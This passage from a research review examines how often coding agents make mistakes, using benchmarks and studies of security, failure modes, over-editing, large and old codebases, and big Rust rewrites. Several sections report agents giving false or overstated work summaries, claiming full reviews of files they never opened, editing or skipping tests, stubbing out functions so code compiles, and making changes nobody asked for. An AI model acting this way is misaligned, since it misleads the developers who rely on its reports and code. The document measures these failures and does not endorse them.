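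Part of the 30% may come from having more code, since a project that doubles in size will usually get more warnings. But complexity still rose after the researchers adjusted for how fast each project was developing. Xia and Miller avoid the effect of project size by counting findings per changed line. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many possible security weaknesses per line as people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. They also added 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities through the outside packages a project relies on.

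Many warnings are false alarms, and a scanner that looks for known patterns will miss most errors in a program's logic. It could easily pass the java-util search, for example, because nothing in that code looks dangerous.

### Security and maintainability under test

Security benchmarks test the finished code instead of searching it for suspicious patterns. SusVibes does this with tasks from real repositories. On this benchmark, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks. The share of *working* patches that were insecure must be higher, because some patches did not work. If 60% of all patches had worked, for instance, two thirds of the working ones would have been insecure.

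In the original SusVibes results, which Kadam also summarizes, most working patches were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. On SecureVibeBench, another benchmark built from real repositories, even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure. Benchmarks like these focus on code where a security mistake is possible, so the average change would presumably be insecure much less often.

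Fewer studies compare AI assistants with people, and most of those involve older tools. Kadam describes a study by Asare and colleagues that gave Copilot situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the repaired version, but less consistently than a person would. That comparison favors Copilot, because a person had already made the mistake in every situation. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This misplaced confidence could also make developers less careful when reviewing an agent's patch.

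SlopCodeBench tests maintainability by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Kadam reports that the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python repositories and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay. Both problems worsened in most runs as the programs developed. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline.

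But a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited in He and colleagues' study of the 802 developers, found that code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to extend than code written without it. A person had worked on that code from the start, while the agents in SlopCodeBench kept building on their own earlier work.

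## What kinds of mistakes do coding agents make?

A coding agent has to understand a request, find the relevant code, plan a change, edit the files, check the result and report what it did. It can make mistakes at any of these steps, and several research teams have studied recorded runs to find out where they happen.

### From the request to the report

Some mistakes happen because the request doesn't make clear how much an agent should change. OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data, was removing spaces from the ends of values in tab-separated files even when the user had turned that option off. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct fix must leave the handling of comma-separated files unchanged, which the bug report doesn't mention. An agent that changes the import code for both formats fixes the reported bug but wrongly changes how OpenRefine handles comma-separated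 files.

An agent may search close to the code it needs to change and still pick the wrong file. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a search system whose first choice of file was wrong on 55 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 22 of those tasks, the system had explored the right area, often opening the right file. On another 15, it chose a different file in the right folder.

An agent can also find the right code but plan the wrong repair. On some high-resolution screens, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display. A bug made it save the doubled value, so each time someone saved and reloaded a figure, its resolution doubled again. The official fix changes three lines so that matplotlib saves the original value. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines an agent's attempt at this task. The agent found the right file but edited four display files to prevent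 the doubling itself. *OmniCode* calls this a wrong-layer fix.

Agents can also make more basic mistakes in the edit itself. On a Django task that needed a one-line fix, GPT-4 found the right file but made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. *ChainSWE* (2026) reports a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted a patch containing only a script that reproduced the bug.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the last two steps. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it load in 19 milliseconds and told the user it should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

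### Which step fails most often

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to answer this question from 163 bug fixes and new features in 31 Python and Java repositories. For each task, a model studied the merged change, its tests and the discussion around it. It then listed the requirements the request had left unstated, an average of 4.5 per task, and wrote a step-by-step plan. Two of the researchers reviewed every list and plan.

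Three harnesses, each paired with six models, attempted every task twice and solved 31.5% on average. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared each failed run with the list and the plan and recorded the first step where the run went wrong.

| Where the run first went wrong | Share of all runs, lowest to highest pairing |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5–17.8% |
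| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

These are shares of all runs, including successful ones. On average, 46.7% of runs failed at understanding or planning, which is about two thirds of the failures.

The judge model's classifications matched people's on 46 of 50 failed runs, so it seems to apply the rules much as a person would. But the rules attribute more failures to the early steps, because they count a run that both misses a requirement and contains a coding error only as a misunderstanding. Some of the unstated requirements may be details that no developer could have guessed, a problem that auditors found in Verified and Pro.

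Another of the judge's measurements looks doubtful. For each run, the judge checked which points of the reference plan the agent had covered. OpenCode's runs covered 44% of the points about where to make the change and Claude Code's covered 80%, yet OpenCode solved slightly more tasks. An agent is unlikely to fix code it hasn't found, so Zhou and colleagues may partly be measuring how much each agent writes down.

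Other researchers report different shares for each kind of mistake. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which covers 900 attempts by three models, attributes 29.2% of the failures to misunderstanding the problem and only 7% to failing to locate the code. But on large systems, *LoLBench* (2026) reports that failing to locate the code was the largest source of failure for 19 of 28 agents. These results conflict less than they seem to, because in nearly all of LoLBench's location failures the agent found some of the right files and missed others, and another team could reasonably have classified those as partial fixes.

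*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by what went wrong in the finished code. Its tasks are changes to repositories for machine-learning systems, such as adding a check on incoming data.

| Share of each agent's failed tasks | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs but does the wrong thing | 56.8% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
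| Failed or missing import | 20.5% | 20.0% | 34.7% |
| Missing dependency | 13.6% | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| Missing file | 4.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Syntax error | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unreadable configuration or data | 1.1% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Tests ran out of time | 0% | 14.0% | 1.3% |

Over half of Sonnet's failures were import or dependency problems, which running the program would often expose. Codex completed 31.2% of the tasks but passed 68.7% of the individual tests, so many of its failed attempts were partly correct. Tran and colleagues generated the tasks and tests from the repositories' contents instead of collecting real requests, so the mix of errors in everyday work may differ.

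### Nineteen agents on the same 500 tasks

Recorded runs can also show which habits are associated with failure, but task difficulty confounds the comparison. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. To control for difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção analyzed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 Verified tasks, with only a few runs missing. On 416 of these tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed, so the researchers could compare successful and failed runs on the same task.

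Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, which is a common finding. But the pattern reversed when different agents attempted the same task. The agents that succeeded took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6), so run length alone is a poor predictor of failure.

How the agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on checking (0.50). Agents that edited more in their first ten steps solved fewer (−0.78). Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step and solved almost 80%.

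These correlations compare whole agents, so they don't show that reading first causes success. A newer model may read more before editing and also write better code for other reasons. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checking.

Which tasks an agent failed depended more on its model than on its harness. Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses had the same outcome on 93% of tasks. Given their scores, they would have matched on about 67% if their successes had been unrelated. Agents with the same harness but different models had the same outcome on 47% to 88% of tasks. A company that switches harness but keeps the same strong model will probably see many of the same mistakes.

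All the agents failed on 55 of the tasks, and 12 of those needed only a small change to one file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches for these 12 with the reference solutions. The agents had found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. The researchers attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about where or how widely to change the code, as in the matplotlib case. That count may be too high, because some of these tasks may have unfair tests. In one Django task, the patches apparently differed because the agent used the fix proposed in the issue, while the reference solution used another design.

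### Changes that miss a second place

Many incomplete patches contain a correct change that the agent needed to repeat or connect somewhere else, an omission that FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria penalize. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. In simplified form, the code now looked like this:

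```python
def search(query, page_size=20000):
    ...

search(query, page_size=100)
```

The page's ordinary search and its refresh button both still asked for 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

Agents often leave work incomplete when a change has to spread through a project. *Update from Hell* (2026) tests agents on upgrading the outside packages that a project uses. In 78 of 146 failures (53%), Copilot's command-line agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash left the upgrade incomplete, for example by keeping some calls to the old version. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on adding features to existing AI agents such as Aider and OpenHands. Of the 33 runs that delivered anything, 28 left some requested features missing, unfinished or never called by the rest of the program.

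When a change requires edits in more than one place, an agent may miss one of them, or know about it and still not make the edit. *WideSWE* (2026), which tests changes that span several repositories, counts these two mistakes separately. In one task involving the game engine Godot, the agent correctly diagnosed a problem in the calling code but left that code unchanged. Better search tools would help only with the first kind of mistake.

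Some patches that look incomplete may still solve the user's problem. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a Django bug in which the command that opens a database shell starts it with an empty set of environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system). The reference solution changes both the PostgreSQL code that prepares the variables and the shared code that passes them on. Some failed patches changed only the PostgreSQL code and others only the shared code, and combining the two kinds produced a patch that passed. But if the shared code treats an empty set as "inherit the usual variables", the shell should work whatever the PostgreSQL code returns. A patch to the shared code alone may therefore have fixed the shell but failed because the tests also checked the PostgreSQL function.

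### Unrequested changes and oversized patches

Agents also do things nobody asked for. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 repositories and found 16,118 cases where a developer objected to or corrected something an agent had done. In 10.2% of these, the agent had gone beyond the request, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

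Complaints show only the excess that developers notice. Patch size is easier to measure, but a long patch isn't necessarily excessive. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, therefore tested whether each part of a patch was necessary. They split patches that had passed the hidden tests into blocks of neighboring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests failed without a block, they counted it as needed. A patch's score is

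necessity = needed code blocks / all code blocks.

Suppose a patch to the invented online shop has four blocks. The first lets `total` take a percentage, the second passes the percentage from the checkout page, the third rejects discounts above 100% and the fourth changes how the shop displays prices. If the tests fail only when one of the first two is missing, the score is 2/4, or 50%. The limit on discounts is sensible, but it counts as unneeded because no test tries a discount of 150%. The method therefore tends to overstate how much code is unnecessary. It can also miscount blocks that do the same job, since the tests may pass if either one is removed but fail if both are.

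Goel and colleagues applied this test to 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all working in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. On Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are larger, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

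The comparison with developers isn't settled. In a second check, a model wrote small programs to test what each apparently unneeded block did. A block then also counted as needed if it changed the software's behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. By this standard, agents' average necessity on Verified was 4.5 percentage points below the developers', instead of 2.3 points above. But this check favors the developers, because it uses their patches to decide what is needed.

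The unneeded code matters more than its share suggests, because 89% of the probed blocks changed what the software does. Some, for example, made a function raise an error on unusual input or hide one. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix, and hardly any was left over from debugging, so automatically removing temporary files and print statements would barely help.

Models that solve similar shares of tasks can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

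Unneeded code is difficult to remove from a patch once it has been written. Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify every block and drop those they couldn't defend. The models found only 36% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. An automatic method that removed any block if the agent's tests and the project's older tests still passed without it caught 67% of the unneeded blocks, but 11% of the patches then failed the hidden tests.

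### Reports of work that the agent has not done

Developers who delegate a task often read the agent's summary before the code, or instead of it. Yang and colleagues compared 435 summaries from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the summaries, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The share of faulty work may be different, since a summary can misdescribe good work and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. Most summaries contain several claims, and the study's published accuracy figures for its detection tool imply that about a fifth of the claims it could check were false or unsupported.

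To find out what agents get wrong in their reports, Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected:

- 69% overstated what the work had achieved.
- 13% misreported a number, an action or the result of a check.
- 12% gave an unsupported or incorrect technical explanation.
- 8% credited real work to the wrong place, such as an edit to a different page.

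A claim could fall into more than one group. Users caught all of these claims, so the mix among unnoticed ones may be different. Sorting out each problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Passing tests does little to prevent false reports by agents, because a report can claim more than the tests covered. In one case, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Two index tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the step for tables whose keys were already in the new format.

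Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, including code. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading one line counted as opening a file. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The study tested reviews rather than edits, but its results are a reason to doubt an agent's statement that it has checked every place a change might affect.

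Another model can catch many of an agent's false reports if it has access to the agent's records. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra only to look for false claims, it found 60% of them. With instructions based on the known kinds of false claim, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false.

### Which mistakes get past the tests

Tests readily catch code that doesn't run, including most syntax errors, missing imports and missing dependencies. They catch an incomplete change or a fix in the wrong layer only if they cover the part that the agent got wrong. The agents' own tests are weak evidence that a patch is correct. In the 12 small tasks that nobody solved, the agents' patches passed these tests, but the tests reflected the same mistaken idea of the problem as the patches.

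Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small bugs into the patched code to see how many different tests would catch. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the projects' older tests in the same files and 77% for the hidden tests. But the agents' tests caught only 31% of the bugs in unneeded code, compared with 73% in needed code.

Somebody therefore has to read the patch to find unrequested behavior, duplicated logic and broken conventions, and compare the agent's report with the records to find false claims. They should also check any changes to the tests, since an agent may alter tests to match its faulty code.

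### Which mistakes have become rarer

Syntax errors were a serious problem for GPT-4 but account for few or none of the more recent failures in MLOps-Bench. For other mistakes, the best evidence comes from developer complaints that Tang and colleagues tracked from February 2025 to April 2026.

| What the developer objected to | Share of complaints | Change in share over time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Up |
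| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Unclear |
| Agent misreported its work | 22.6% | Up |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Down |
| Agent misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Down |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10.2% | Down |
| Agent ran commands incorrectly | 2.9% | Unclear |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a complaint can have several causes. Complaints per developer message also fell, so faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach became rarer in absolute terms too. Because of that fall, false reports and broken instructions may not have become more frequent, even though their share of complaints grew.

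Part of the overall fall may come from a change in how people work. Command-line sessions had fewer complaints per message than sessions in code editors and made up more of the later data. Developers who delegate longer tasks may also see less of what the agent does and have fewer chances to object. Tang and colleagues could count only mistakes that a developer noticed and mentioned in the conversation, so they probably missed many unneeded edits and false reports.

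## Do error rates rise in large, old or private codebases?

Companies often use coding agents on codebases that are larger, older and more often private than those in most benchmarks, and they ask for bigger changes. Any of these four differences could explain a higher error rate. Most studies vary several of them at once, so it is hard to tell what error rate a company with a small private codebase, for example, should expect.

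### How each factor could cause errors

Suppose the invented online shop moves its warehouse and payroll programs into the same repository. The edit that lets `total` take a percentage off the basket is the same as before, but the agent has more code to search and can fit a smaller share of it into the model's context, the text the model can take into account at once. The warehouse program may call `total` from a file that the agent never opens.

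A larger change is harder even in a small repository. If the discount also has to appear on invoices, refunds and emails, the agent has to get more edits right and keep them consistent.

Age causes different problems. If nobody has touched the shop's code for six years, some of the libraries it uses will have changed or disappeared, and the people who could explain its odder parts may have left.

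A model's familiarity with a codebase also matters. It can't have learned the layout and conventions of private code in training, however small or new the project is.

### Repository size

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 212 small changes from the histories of eight open-source C projects. Each change affected a single function, and the typical bug fix changed four lines. The model received a description of the change, the function's name and the whole file. It had one attempt and could not search the project or run anything. Two doctoral students judged every patch by comparing it with the human version and tracing inputs through the code.

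| Project | Lines of code | Median file length | Changes | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jansson | 4,142 | 667 | 20 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| packcc | 5,443 | 4,465 | 5 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| libhl | 5,849 | 557 | 20 | 55% | 30% | 35% |
| Collections-C | 6,746 | 493 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Vsftpd | 16,415 | 656 | 26 | 35% | 15% | 19% |
| Bison | 25,480 | 430 | 24 | 42% | 17% | 29% |
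| FFmpeg | 1,340,782 | 1,066 | 75 | 13% | 5% | 12% |
| wolfSSL | 1,495,448 | 23,923 | 22 | 15% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did worst on the two projects with over a million lines, FFmpeg (audio and video) and wolfSSL (encryption). But the models did not have to find the right code in any project, so the difficulty of searching a large repository can't explain the difference. Hidden dependencies might explain some of it. Of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches, 18 would not compile because they used names that did not exist. An agent able to search the project and compile its code could catch this mistake.

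File length is another possible cause. The files where GPT-4o succeeded averaged 1,317 lines, against 4,972 where it failed. Much of that gap could come from differences between projects, since wolfSSL has both very long files and specialized code. Within FFmpeg, GPT-4o succeeded on six of 37 changes in the shorter files and four of 38 in the longer ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen3-Coder's score of zero on wolfSSL is based on only eight patches, because the other files were too long for the researchers' laptop to process.

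The large projects' tests missed nearly all of these failures. GPT-4o's patches passed FFmpeg's test suite in all 56 cases where it ran, but the students judged only ten of the 75 patches correct. Many of the original changes did not include a test for the new behavior, so even a patch that did nothing could pass.

One of the worst mistakes occurred in a small project, the parser generator packcc. GPT-4o had to add support for an escaped backslash, but it also deleted the code that handled three other escape sequences, and the tests failed. GPT-4o deleted unrelated code in nine of its 212 patches, and only two of those nine were among the 97 patches for FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

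The success rates are out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two are small models that can run on a laptop, and none of them worked as an agent. It is unclear whether the gap between large and small projects would remain with a current agent that can search and run the code.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) provides more recent evidence on repository size, though it measures review comments instead of errors. Farrag looked for comments that name existing code outside the change. For example, one reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function," referring to a helper in a file that the agent had not touched. Such comments made up 6.5% of the 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository.

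In the 1,845 repositories with comments on both agents' and people's pull requests, the odds that a reviewer mentioned existing code rose with repository size by a factor of 1.40 for agents and 1.41 for people. The rise should be steeper for agents if they lose track of large repositories more than people do. Some of Farrag's other comparisons show a slightly steeper rise for agents, and others do not. A simpler explanation for the rise is that larger repositories have more existing code for reviewers to mention, whoever wrote the patch. The rise occurred mainly between small and mid-sized repositories. Above 1,500 code files, the estimate was close to no change, but very uncertain. The program used to search comments missed more than half of these mentions, and it may have missed more at some repository sizes than at others.

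Russo's comparison of pull requests also suggests that size isn't the main reason projects differ. Farrag notes that large differences between repositories remained after the comparison accounted for the size and age of the codebase.

### Larger and more widely spread changes

The changes in *WideSWE* are much larger than those Chong and colleagues used. Each of its 120 tasks is a feature or bug fix that requires edits in two or three repositories. The median reference solution changes 416 lines in 13 files, including tests and documentation. The best of seven agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, completed 42.5% of the tasks.

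Much of that 57.5% error rate comes from counting a task as failed unless the agent succeeds in every repository. The same agent succeeded in 64% of individual repositories, and on 83% of tasks it succeeded in at least one.

| Repositories to change | Tasks | Success per repository | Expected task success if repositories were independent | Actual task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 107 | 63.1% | 0.631² = 39.8% | 43.0% |
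| Three | 13 | 66.7% | 0.667³ = 29.6% | 38.5% |

The agent did slightly better than expected if its success in one repository were independent of its success in the others. Adding a third repository did not lower its success in each one, though there are too few three-repository tasks to be sure. A company that counts each repository's patch separately would report an error rate of 36% for the same work.

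*WideSWE* also compares two ways of dividing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 89 tasks with the same prompt in two setups, working on all the repositories together or on each one in a separate run. It solved 36 tasks in the joint runs and 32 in the separate runs, which used about three times as many model requests. It solved twelve tasks only in the joint runs and eight only in the separate runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

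Two opposite effects may explain the similar totals. Separate runs solved more bug-fix tasks than joint runs (13 of 29, against 10) but fewer feature tasks (19 of 60, against 26). When the joint run had left a necessary repository unchanged, a separate run fixed it 60% of the time, compared with only 9% when the joint run had tried and failed. So a narrower assignment helps an agent that would otherwise miss part of the work, but it also removes useful information. In one Ansible task, the separate run wrote incompatible code because it made wrong assumptions about the other repository, while the joint run read that repository and matched it.

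Scores on benchmarks with larger tasks, such as FrontierCode 2.0, are weaker evidence, because other things change as well.

### Old code

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, tested whether agents can make old projects run on current software.

The 193 Python and 122 Java repositories all passed their own tests in the environment they were written for and failed them in a modern one. Of the Python projects, 47 had no maintainer, and the other 146 were snapshots of active projects from just before a compatibility fix. The agent received only the broken project, with no description of the fault, and was told to repair the source code without editing the tests or installing other versions of libraries.

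Agents often edited the tests anyway, so Lin and colleagues scored each Python patch both as submitted and with the test edits removed. For two of the five agents, they also repeated the experiment with test edits blocked.

| Agent | Patch as submitted | Test edits removed afterwards | Test edits blocked during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 51.8% | 49.7% | – |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
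| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |

For the four agents that used Claude Code, 38% to 53% of the apparent successes depended on edits to the tests. About 90% of these edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an abandoned testing library, and the rest were direct evasions, such as skipping a test. Human maintainers also changed tests in 9.9% of their compatibility fixes.

Removing the agents' test edits afterwards understates their ability. Kimi's success rate rose from 22.8% to 41.5% when it was clear from the start that it could not edit the tests and had to find another repair. Kimi's 77% error rate therefore reflects its compliance with the rules as much as its ability to repair old code.

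Passing the old tests did not guarantee a usable program either. Lin and colleagues examined 34 unmaintained Python projects that had passed after a rescue:

- Five had no meaningful repair, in some cases because the project had not needed one.
- Seven failed when the researchers used the software for its intended purpose.
- Five worked in normal use, but the rescue had broken something else.
- Five worked but had faults that the rescue had not caused.
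- Twelve worked, with no new fault found.

So at least 12 of the 34 rescues (35%) either failed in use or caused a regression, even though the tests passed.

Part of the difficulty seems to come from how widely a change spreads through the code. Most agents handled repairs within one file well. On 14 projects that needed coordinated changes throughout the code, each of the four Claude Code agents repaired at most two, while GPT-5.2 in Codex repaired all 14. That perfect score partly reflects how the projects were selected. The researchers classified projects by their successful repairs, so a project that no agent repaired could not be among the 14.

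These results show that agents often fail at modernizing old code, but not that age raises their error rate on ordinary requests. To test that, researchers would need to have agents make similar changes in old and recent code. Some models' training data may also include the maintainers' fixes for the 146 snapshots.

### Private code

SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks come from start-ups and its public tasks from open-source projects, so a gap between the two scores can't be attributed to unfamiliar code alone.

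Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built entirely from private code that companies licensed to the lab. One task is to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the outside service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem and still issue the invoice. The agent has to work out how the existing code represents these rules.

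Eight agents each attempted ten tasks, with eight tries per task. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest resolution rate, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, 16.2%. Error rates thus ranged from about 61% to 84%.

Each score comes from 80 runs, but as with the repeated attempts on DeepSWE, those runs provide less information than 80 different tasks would. If *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, then *n* tasks with *k* runs each are worth about

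*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. For Fable's 38.8%, this gives:

| Share of variation between tasks (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | ±11 points |
| 0.25 | 29 | ±18 points |
| 0.5 | 18 | ±23 points |
| 0.75 | 13 | ±27 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±30 points |

The true share is probably high. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on four tasks and 5% of the time on the other six would score 39%, with a *ρ* of 0.73. Running each task a thousand times instead of eight would barely help. At a *ρ* of 0.75, it would raise the equivalent number of trials only from 12.8 to 13.3. These margins are rough because the usual formula works poorly with so few tasks.

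Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four successful runs out of 80. A single task could create a gap of eight runs if one agent always solved it and the other never did. The ranking also conflicts with *WideSWE*, where GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 42.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 10.8%. Gemini ran in Claude Code on WideSWE and in Google's own harness on Real-SWE, which may explain part of the reversal.

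Real-SWE shows that agents in September 2026 still failed most attempts at some realistic company tasks. It can't show how many of those failures happened because the code was private, since the tasks also involve complicated business rules, several connected services and brief instructions.

### Two very large rewrites

Two projects from 2026 seem to contradict these high error rates. One is the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In May, Bun's creator, Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of AI use at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

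GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent, also in Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the new code is 800,000 lines long. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub replaced the old code in stages and kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but InfoQ also mentions automated testing and human review.

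A translation is easier to specify than most changes because the old program already defines what the new one should do, even in cases nobody has documented. Bun also had an unusually good way to check the result. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version, and on Linux they made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

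The first draft of Bun's new code did not work. Fixing one structural problem exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, and 972 test files failed in the first full automated run. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked through these failures, and at least two other copies checked the code each one wrote for faults. The low final error rate came from this repeated checking and repair, which most benchmarks don't measure because they grade a single attempt.

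Sumner also watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. At first, the agents ran commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and within a few hours the agents had stopped using them.

Tests alone would probably not have been enough. The agents in *RepoRescue* could also run a full test suite, but they worked without supervision. In an estimated 32% to 76% of failed sessions, depending on the agent, the agent ended with an optimistic message while tests were still failing. Sumner, by contrast, kept the work going until every test passed.

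By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, users and developers had found 19 regressions in Bun, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one line changed like this:

```text
Zig:   assert(graph.insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. But Rust removes `debug_assert!` from the version users receive, so the program no longer added the file, and automatic page updates failed in some projects. The developers' test version still worked. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

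Nineteen regressions in roughly 780,000 lines of Rust is about one per 41,000 lines. That rate isn't comparable with a benchmark's error rate, which counts failed tasks, and it covers only the faults people had noticed. Many people were already using the new code, because Anthropic's Claude Code had included it since June. But Willison (2026) found on July 19 that Bun itself had released the code only in a preview version, which left many kinds of use untested.

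In a smaller rewrite with an even stricter check, the developer of the Ladybird browser, whom Willison quotes, used agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust. He directed the work through hundreds of small prompts, required the new code's output to match the old code's exactly, and reported no regressions. Projects like these are a favorable sample, since people are less likely to write about rewrites they abandoned. Still, they show that a very large change in a large repository doesn't have to end with a high error rate.

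### Which factor has a controlled test?

Familiarity is the factor that has been tested most directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with disguised projects, scores fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. The full drop is the relevant figure for a company with private code, because a model has neither memorized fixes nor general knowledge of the project. The size of the drop is uncertain and may differ for newer models.

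Cuadron and Gupta partly tested whether the amount of work matters by giving agents chains of requests, which the agents completed much less often than single requests. The experiment in *WideSWE* changed both how much work each run covered and how much code the agent could see, so it can't separate their effects.

None of these studies varied a repository's size or age while keeping the request the same. Researchers could test the effect of size by giving agents the same task in a full repository and in a copy without the unrelated code. Age is harder to isolate, but they could request the same new feature in an old project before and after its maintainers modernized it.

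## What happens when requests are vague or change along the way?

Most benchmarks give an agent one detailed task description and grade one patch. Developers often write much less, look at what the agent did and then ask for something else. They also ask for work that benchmarks leave out, such as explaining how existing code behaves.

### What developers ask for

JetBrains, which makes code editors, analyzed 4,782 sessions in which engineers used a coding agent inside its products. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) reports that about half of the sessions contained a single message from the engineer, a third contained at least three, and roughly a tenth contained eight or more. First messages averaged 31 words, and later ones averaged 16 to 19.

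A language model sorted the developers' roughly 14,000 messages by type. Bug fixes made up 25.9% and new features 18.9%, whereas these two types account for 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The other messages included requests to plan a change, review code, run a command or answer a question. The labels are approximate, since three models assigned the same label only 76.1% of the time.

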